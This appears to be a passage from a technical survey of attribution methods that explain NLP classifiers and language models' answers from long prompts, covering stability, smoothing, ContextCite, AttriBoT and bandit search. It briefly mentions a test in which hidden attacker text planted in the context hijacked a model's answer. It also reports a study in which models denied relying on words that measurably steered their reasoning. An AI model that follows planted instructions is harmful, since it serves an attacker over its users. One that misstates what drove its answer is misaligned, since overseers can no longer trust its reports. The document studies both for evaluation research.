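| superb | 0.10 | 0.308 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |
| moving | 0.05 | 0.142 | 0.200 | 3 | 2 |
| film | 0.00 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 2 | tied for last |
| the / a | 0.00 | −0.058 | 0.000 | 4 | tied for last |

The leave-one-out scores do not change because they do not use the fragment whose output changed. The Shapley values change moderately, and the search ranking puts a different word in second place. If the edit had instead changed the output for "the moving film", the leave-one-out score of "superb" would have changed four times as much as its Shapley value. Averaging makes scores more stable than leave-one-out when an edit affects the model's response to nearly complete texts, but less stable when the edit affects only heavily shortened ones.

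Experiments mostly favour averaging. In *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (2022), Yang, Zhang and colleagues attacked five methods by replacing words with others of similar meaning, choosing the replacements that changed the explanation most while leaving the label unchanged. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after replacing one word. The BiLSTM is an older recurrent network.

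| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Plain gradient | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that perturbation-based methods are more stable than gradient-based ones, but in every column of their results Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, is more stable than leave-one-out, a perturbation-based one. Whether a method averages over many versions of the input fits the results better than whether it uses perturbations or gradients. LIME is more stable than leave-one-out, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are both more stable than the plain gradient.

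The attack may have put leave-one-out at a disadvantage to LIME, because it replaced words in order of how much the output fell when it blanked each one, which is nearly the order of the leave-one-out scores. With a random order, the correlation on SST-2 with BERT rose to 0.76 for leave-one-out and 0.84 for LIME, which halved the gap. Some replacements also changed the meaning, such as "special" for "movie". Four postgraduates rated the similarity of the texts from 1 to 3, averaging about 2.7 or 2.8 for one replaced word and 2.1 to 2.4 for three.

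Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on 180 SST-2 texts with BERT. The top word changed in 74% of cases for LIME and 59% for leave-one-out, though the top-5 overlap was similar, at 0.51 and 0.55. They used a different procedure to produce the edits, and these percentages count only changes in the top word, which LIME's sampling noise can cause without any edit. Neither study tested Shapley values or a search method. The evidence therefore supports the belief that averaging stabilises attributions for LIME under synonym attacks, but not in general.

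### Smoothing over nearby texts

Another kind of averaging takes the mean of the attributions computed on many slightly edited copies of the text. Yeh and colleagues, who introduced the infidelity test, showed that averaging over nearby inputs makes an attribution less sensitive to small changes and, under certain conditions, doesn't increase its infidelity.

The reason is easiest to see when the same random edits apply before and after a change to the text. The smoothed attribution then changes by the average of the individual changes. Changes in different directions partly cancel, so the smoothed attribution can't change by more than their average size. This holds only approximately for text, because "moving" and its replacement may have different synonyms.

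For infidelity, let $z$ be a randomly edited text, $\phi_i(z)$ the score of word $i$ in it, and $\Delta_D(z)$ the fall in the output when one deletes the words $D$. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i(z)-\Delta_D(z)\Big]\Big)^2\le\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in D}\phi_i(z)-\Delta_D(z)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The left side is the squared error of the smoothed attribution when it predicts the average fall over the nearby texts. The attribution predicts the fall for the original text equally well only if the model responds to deletions similarly in all of these texts.

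The example with "the" and "a" does not meet this condition. Averaging the Shapley values of the two texts gives "superb" 0.279 and "film" 0.029 in both, so these scores are perfectly stable. But averaging worsens the prediction for deleting "superb" and "film" from the original text. The predicted fall shrinks from 0.37 to 0.31, while the actual fall is 0.80, so the squared error rises from 0.19 to 0.24.

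Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, tested a smoothing method called MeTFA on text. They replaced each word with a synonym with probability 0.5 and explained ten such texts with LEMNA, a sampling method designed for recurrent networks. For each word, they averaged only the scores within a confidence interval for the median, which removes extreme values. On toxic comments and film reviews, the smoothed scores varied less when random synonyms replaced words in the input. On the toxic comments, deleting the top-ranked words also lowered the classifier's output more with smoothed scores than with unsmoothed ones, so smoothing did not visibly reduce faithfulness.

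However, the smoothed version used ten times as many model runs as a single explanation, and averaging ten noisy explanations would reduce sampling error even without any edits. Giving LEMNA ten times as many samples on the original text would show how much the synonyms contributed. Smoothing may also make explanations slightly less faithful on unedited inputs. In tests on images with the sampling method RISE, it lowered a faithfulness score on the original images from 0.40 to 0.37, while raising it on noisy copies from 0.38 to 0.85.

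The guarantee from MeTFA's confidence intervals is limited to the median score across random edits of the text. A score from a randomly edited text is equally likely to fall above or below this median. With ten scores, the chance that at most one falls below it is 11/1,024, and the chance that at most one falls above it is the same. The second-lowest and second-highest scores therefore enclose the median about 98% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores.

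The same reasoning can bound the flip rate. If 300 random edits leave the top word unchanged, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such edits would change it, since at a rate of 1%, all 300 would leave it unchanged less than 5% of the time. But this doesn't rule out a rare edit that an attacker could find. If ten words each have four synonyms, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost ten million, possible texts, and a guarantee against attack has to cover all of them.

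### Whether an unstable attribution is wrong

People who rely on explanations have good reason to want them to be stable under small edits. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors objected to explanations from smaller models because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag. A doctor who saw two different explanations for nearly identical patient records would reasonably doubt both. Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that similar reasoning calls for similar explanations supports this concern.

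But these tests check only that the label stays the same, and a model can reach the same label in different ways. In one of Ivankay and colleagues' examples, a news item about a new Intel chip kept its "science and technology" label while the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95. Any attribution whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a fixed baseline had to change too. Attacks make such cases more likely because they search for edits that strongly affect the explanation and often the model. If the edit made the model rely on different words, an attribution that stayed the same would be wrong.

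Stability is therefore a reasonable requirement only when the model's behaviour is stable. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) tries to separate changes caused by the model from changes caused by the explanation method. It compares how much an explanation changes after an edit to the text with how much it changes when the text stays the same and only the model's output probabilities change slightly. A large change in the second case would suggest that the explanation method is fragile.

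### Checking the model's marginal contributions

For word deletion, one can check directly whether the model's behaviour changed. One matches the words of the two texts, so that "the" corresponds to "a", and then measures each top-ranked word's marginal contribution in the same random partial contexts before and after the edit. This is the same measurement proposed for detecting whether search exploits odd fragments.

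If an edit changes the ranking but barely changes the contributions, the cause is sampling noise, a near-tie or a feature of the method, such as the way LIME merges repeated words. If the contributions change in line with the attribution, the attribution correctly reflects a change in the model's behavior.

In the four-word example, the contribution of "film" changes in only one partial context, the one with the article and "moving", where it falls from 0.70 to zero. This accounts for the whole fall in its Shapley value, so the instability came from the model. It may not matter to a reader, because the only output that changed was for a two-word fragment that nobody would submit. It therefore makes sense to report contexts with few missing words separately from heavily shortened ones.

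Leave-one-out needs no sampling for this check, because each score is already a word's marginal contribution in the full text. With a fixed model, any change in a score reflects a real change in the model's response to that deletion, but a change in rank may be trivial if the scores were nearly tied. For averaging and search, testing three words in thirty contexts takes 360 model runs across the two texts. That is practical for auditing a few disputed explanations, but too slow to repeat for every candidate edit in an attack.

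## Attributing a language model's answer to a long prompt

When a language model answers questions from retrieved documents, the prompt may contain thousands of words, and each model call takes far more computation than a call to a small classifier. Attribution methods for such prompts are designed to use only a few dozen calls.

They also need a new quantity to explain, because the output is text and not the probability of a label. The usual choice is to generate the answer once, hold it fixed, and measure how likely the model is to write the same answer from an altered prompt. For a question $Q$, a context $C$ and an answer $R$ with tokens $r_1,\ldots,r_T$, the log-probability is

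$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid C,Q,r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1}).$$

If deleting a passage lowers the answer's natural log-probability from −2 to −10, the model is $e^8$, or about 3,000, times less likely to give that answer. The model can score a fixed answer in one call because it processes all the answer's tokens at once, whereas generating the answer takes one step per token.

Attribution methods for long prompts score sentences, paragraphs or documents rather than words. This keeps the number of units manageable and makes deletion less destructive, since a prompt with one sentence missing is usually still grammatical.

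*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this task context attribution. The paper distinguishes the sources that caused a model to make a statement from the sources that support it. If a model misreads a passage and states something false, an attribution should point to that passage even though no source supports the statement.

### Fitting a sparse model to half-empty prompts

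ContextCite is an averaging method, and its regression resembles the one behind LIME. It shortens the prompt by keeping each source with probability one half, measures the probability of the original answer under the shortened prompt, and repeats this 32 to 256 times. It then converts each probability to log-odds and fits a linear model with the lasso, whose penalty sets weak scores to zero. The fit weights all the shortened prompts equally, so with unlimited samples and no penalty, each score would be the source's Banzhaf value.

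The penalty helps because usually only a few sources affect the answer. In one example, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 shortened prompts were enough to identify the two responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear model fitted well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained answers from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), Hotpot QA (questions that need several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). Their deletion test removed the one, three or five top-ranked sources and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. A second test, the linear datamodeling score, removed random sets of sources and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. They report that their method, using 32 shortened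 prompts, consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity.

Each test favours a different method. When the deletion test removes one source, leave-one-out gets the best possible result by definition, so ContextCite can at most tie. The linear datamodeling score favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its scores to the same kind of random deletions. Planting an instruction in the context provides a more independent check. When an attacker's hidden text took over the answer, ContextCite ranked that text first more than 95% of the time.

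Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for ContextCite in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They joined a piece of a story to a science passage that answers a question, then subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the passage. ContextCite scored between −0.09 and −0.18 on four models. The best method scored up to 5.10, but its attributions are never negative and sum to one, so the difference can't exceed 1. The reported figures therefore can't follow the stated definition, which makes them weak evidence against ContextCite.

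### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways of reducing the cost of leave-one-out:

- Caching. The model reads from left to right, so its internal results for a token depend only on earlier tokens. Deleting passage 60 leaves the results for passages 1 to 59 unchanged, and the program can reuse them. This saves about half the computation without changing the scores, apart from rounding.
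- Hierarchy. The program deletes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects, and builds a shorter prompt from them. It then deletes the sentences of the shorter prompt one at a time.
- Proxy models. A smaller model from the same family scores the large model's answer. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with one of 8 billion reduces the cost to about a ninth.
- Pruning. The small model discards the sources that seem unimportant, and the large model scores the rest.

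The hierarchy assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On examples from Hotpot QA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. On the same dataset, pruning half the sources with a small model kept 90% of the important ones.

A small proxy model can also overstate a passage's importance when the passage states a fact that the large model can supply without the prompt but the small one can't. Deleting the passage would then affect the small model much more than the large one. Pruning can correct this error, because the large model scores the passage again, but it can't bring back a passage that the small model wrongly discarded.

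For answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT sped up attribution more than 300 times, making it 30 times faster than generating the answer. They also report that AttriBoT stayed closer to the large model's leave-one-out scores than earlier methods did. Their test measures how high an approximation ranks the sources with unusually large leave-one-out scores. Because this measures agreement with leave-one-out, a method that correctly estimated averages over prompts with half their text removed would score lower.

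### Estimating every deletion from derivatives

AttriBoT's approximations have no accuracy guarantee. Liaw and colleagues prove one under an assumption about the model. They give each passage a weight $w_i$ that runs from 0, where the passage is fully present, to 1, where it is excluded from the model's attention. Leave-one-out uses the output $\phi$ when one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

A gradient estimates all these outputs at once, but it can be zero even when a full deletion has a large effect. The method therefore adds higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which describe how the gradient changes. It estimates these terms from derivatives along random directions, then deletes only the passages whose estimates look least reliable.

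The assumption, called stability, limits the size of these terms. Let $T^{(r)}$ hold the coefficients of order $r$, and let its norm be the square root of the sum of their squares. The output is stable if, for every $B>0$ and every order $r\ge1$,

$$\|T^{(r)}\|\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where $\alpha$ doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The guarantee uses $B=4$, so each further order has a limit a quarter as large. Since the norm adds up over all passages and their combinations, only a few of them can have large effects, however long the prompt is.

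Under this assumption, the number of calls that suffices to estimate all $n$ leave-one-out values within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with probability 0.99, is

$$O\left(\min\left\{n,\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right).$$

For a fixed accuracy, this number stops growing as the prompt gets longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of call can do better by more than a constant factor.

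The practical gain is less clear. A call here can return gradients and higher derivatives as well as an output, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals. The constants in the proof are also large, giving more than 19,000 calls for $\varepsilon=1/16$ and a 1% chance of failure. With 100 passages, the algorithm would instead delete each one in turn.

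The only experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and 12 passages, one of which contained the answer. Liaw and colleagues scored that passage exactly and estimated the others from eight random directions in each of 128 trials. The coefficients shrank over the four measured orders, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that direct deletion may be faster at this size.

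### Spending calls on promising passages

A greedy search for the best ranking of 100 passages would take up to 10,100 calls. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, take one idea from search, which is to let early results decide what to test next. A bandit problem is that of a gambler who has to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. In their method, CAMAB, the machines are sentences and the payout is the average log-probability per token of the original answer:

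1. Start with a vague belief about each sentence's effect, in the form of a normal distribution.
2. Draw one plausible effect for each sentence from the current beliefs.
3. Build a prompt from the sentences whose drawn effects are positive, and measure the payout.
4. Update the beliefs by linear regression, and repeat until the calls run out. The means of the final beliefs are the scores.

The method repeatedly adds and removes sentences whose effects are uncertain, while dropping those that look useless and keeping the promising ones. This is an efficient way to find a set of sentences that supports the answer, much like a search for high sufficiency. It is less suited to measuring how much each sentence contributes, because estimating a sentence's effect requires prompts without it as well as prompts with it. Pan and colleagues warn that the method may settle on a suboptimal solution if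 it explores too little.

They tested it on 10,000 examples from each of the three datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used. The table gives the average fall in log-probability for Llama-3.1-8B after removing the top-ranked sentences, when each method had a budget of 40 calls.

| Dataset | Sentences removed | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotpot QA | 1 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.429 | 0.024 |
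| Hotpot QA | 5 | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.103 |
| CNN DailyMail | 1 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.073 |
| CNN DailyMail | 5 | 1.129 | 1.041 | 1.025 | 0.389 |
| TyDi QA | 1 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| TyDi QA | 5 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.631 | 0.373 |

CAMAB clearly outperformed SHAP on Hotpot QA, but its lead on the other two datasets was small or absent when one sentence was removed. On a second measure, the similarity of the answers before and after deletion, CAMAB with 40 calls did better than SHAP with 60 on both question-answering datasets, but not on the news summaries.

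The comparison with ContextCite is less fair, because ContextCite kept its own log-odds target while the other two methods used average log-probability, which is closer to what the deletion test measures. The main comparison also omits leave-one-out, although it may have been feasible for some prompts. To check agreement with human annotators, Pan and colleagues used 200 Hotpot QA examples with at most 40 sentences each. Exact leave-one-out would have needed at most 41 calls per example, one above the budget. Annotators had marked CAMAB's top sentence as evidence in 78% of these examples, compared with 68% for SHAP's, though this measures only plausibility.

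### One hundred passages and 64 calls

Suppose a prompt has 100 passages and the budget is 64 calls. Exact leave-one-out needs 101 calls, one for the full prompt and one for each deleted passage. With 64 calls, 37 passages would go untested, so a single decisive passage would have a 37% chance of being missed.

If the limit is on computation rather than the number of calls, caching is enough to stay within it. A deletion changes the model's results for half the prompt on average, so with caching, all 100 deletions take about as much computation as 50 full runs. A proxy also fits within the limit. Scoring every passage with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as 12 runs of the 70-billion-parameter model, which leaves enough for exact scores on the 51 most promising passages.

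If only the number of calls matters, a two-level hierarchy can divide the passages into ten groups of ten. Scoring the full prompt and then deleting each group in turn takes 11 calls, and 50 more can test every passage in the five groups with the largest effects. Deleting each of these passages from the full prompt gives exact leave-one-out scores for half the passages. AttriBoT instead deletes them from the shortened prompt, which takes one more call but less computation. Its scores then describe a different prompt from the one the model answered.

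A sparse fit has 64 outputs with which to estimate 100 effects and an intercept. Infinitely many linear models match such data perfectly, so the fit depends on most effects being zero. Suppose three passages add 4, 3 and 1 to the log-probability and the rest add nothing. The simplest estimate of a passage's effect is the average output with it minus the average output without it. The three effects give the outputs a variance of (16 + 9 + 1)/4 = 6.5, so for an irrelevant passage this difference has a standard error of

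$$\frac{2\sqrt{6.5}}{\sqrt{64}}\approx0.64.$$

Among 97 irrelevant passages, the largest difference due to chance would usually exceed 1.5 and hide the third passage, which is worth 1. Once the fit accounts for the two strong passages, the remaining variance is 0.25 and the standard error falls to about 0.13, so the third passage stands out.

The hierarchy also finds all three, but the methods differ when many passages matter. If 30 passages each add 0.5, as might happen in a summary, the five best groups contain at least half of them, and the hierarchy gives each passage in those groups an exact score. The sparse fit must find 30 small effects from 64 outputs and will probably miss many.

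### Duplicates and passages that need each other

These calculations assume that the effects of passages add up. This assumption can fail because retrieved documents often repeat each other, and sometimes an answer needs facts from two of them. Suppose losing the necessary information lowers the log-probability by 8. The table gives each relevant passage's score under three methods, assuming unlimited samples and no penalty for the linear fit.

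| What the answer needs | Leave-one-out | Linear fit to half-empty prompts | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular passage | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Either of two copies | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Any of five copies | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Both of two passages | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Leave-one-out gives duplicate passages scores of zero, which is the saturation problem on a larger scale. Caching, proxies and derivatives can't correct this, because even a perfect approximation of these scores would be zero. Hierarchical search can reveal duplicates if they fall in the same group. Deleting that group lowers the answer's score by 8, while deleting its passages one at a time doesn't change the score, and this mismatch is a useful warning. But with ten random groups of ten, two copies share a group only one time in eleven. When they are in different groups, neither group seems to matter and the program may discard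 both.

The linear fit gives credit to duplicates, but the credit shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five copies, only one prompt in 32 omits all of them. A budget of 64 calls includes two such prompts on average, but about 13% of runs include none and would therefore contain no evidence that the copies matter.

The fit also gives the same score, 4, to each of two duplicate passages and to each of two jointly necessary ones. It therefore predicts a fall of 4 when one passage is deleted, but the true fall is 0 for a duplicate and 8 for a necessary passage. Someone using the scores to shorten a prompt could not tell which passage was safe to drop and which would ruin the answer if dropped. Deleting each passage of a suspicious pair alone, and then both together, distinguishes the two cases in three calls.

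Testing every pair is impossible with 64 calls, because 100 passages form 4,950 pairs. Liaw and colleagues cite earlier work by Kang and colleagues, which guarantees that interactions can be recovered if they are few and randomly located. The second condition is doubtful for retrieved documents, since passages about the same event are the most likely to interact. A precaution that takes less computation is to look for passages that state the same fact and delete them together, as one source.

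Pan and colleagues suggest that CAMAB captures interactions implicitly, through a matrix that records which sentences appeared together. But the update uses only the chosen sentences, not the rewards. The rewards affect the matrix only indirectly, by influencing later choices, so its entries don't measure whether two sentences are redundant or jointly necessary.

### When the model reasons before answering

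Many models now write intermediate steps before a final answer, and holding those steps fixed can hide the prompt's influence. Suppose one passage gives a price of $40, another gives a discount of $10, and the model writes in its reasoning that the customer pays $30. The usual formula keeps everything the model wrote before the final answer, "$30", when scoring only that answer. Deleting the price passage then barely changes the answer's probability, because the fixed reasoning still contains the result.

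*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence through the intermediate text. Its method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score how strongly each part of the prompt and the reasoning affects each later part. It sets negative scores to zero, rescales the scores for each part to add up to 1, and multiplies them along every path from the prompt to the answer.

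Suppose 0.8 of the influence on an answer comes from a reasoning step, and 0.1 comes directly from each of passages A and B. Of the influence on the step, 0.9 comes from A and 0.1 from B. The total for A is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and the total for B is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, although their direct scores are equal.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with five methods that add up only direct influence, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report average improvements of up to 40% on tests that include deletion-based faithfulness and coverage of known evidence. CAGE treats influence as linear. It also discards negative scores, so it can't show that a passage counts against the answer. With leave-one-out scores, 100 passages and 50 reasoning sentences take about 150 calls, because each call can score all the later sentences at once.

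A different solution is to explain the reasoning and the answer together. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted each word of a prompt in turn and measured the change in the average log-probability per token of the whole response. They tested Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on short benchmark questions. When a deletion changed the average by at least 0.1, they asked the model whether its response depended on that word. The models answered no for 9.1% to 68.0% of these words, depending on the model and dataset.

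Jiang and colleagues then blocked the most influential word that the model had labeled irrelevant and generated the response again. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by up to 8.9 percentage points. This suggests that leave-one-out found real and sometimes harmful influences that were missing from the models' own accounts, though they caution that the gains don't prove the blocked words were irrelevant.

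Averaging over the whole response can also hide a change in the part that matters most. If deleting a word lowers the log-probability of the final number by 8 but leaves the other 199 tokens unchanged, the average falls by 0.04, which is below their threshold. Generating new reasoning and a new answer after each deletion would measure the total effect directly, but it would take a full generation for every passage, and several if the model samples its words at random.
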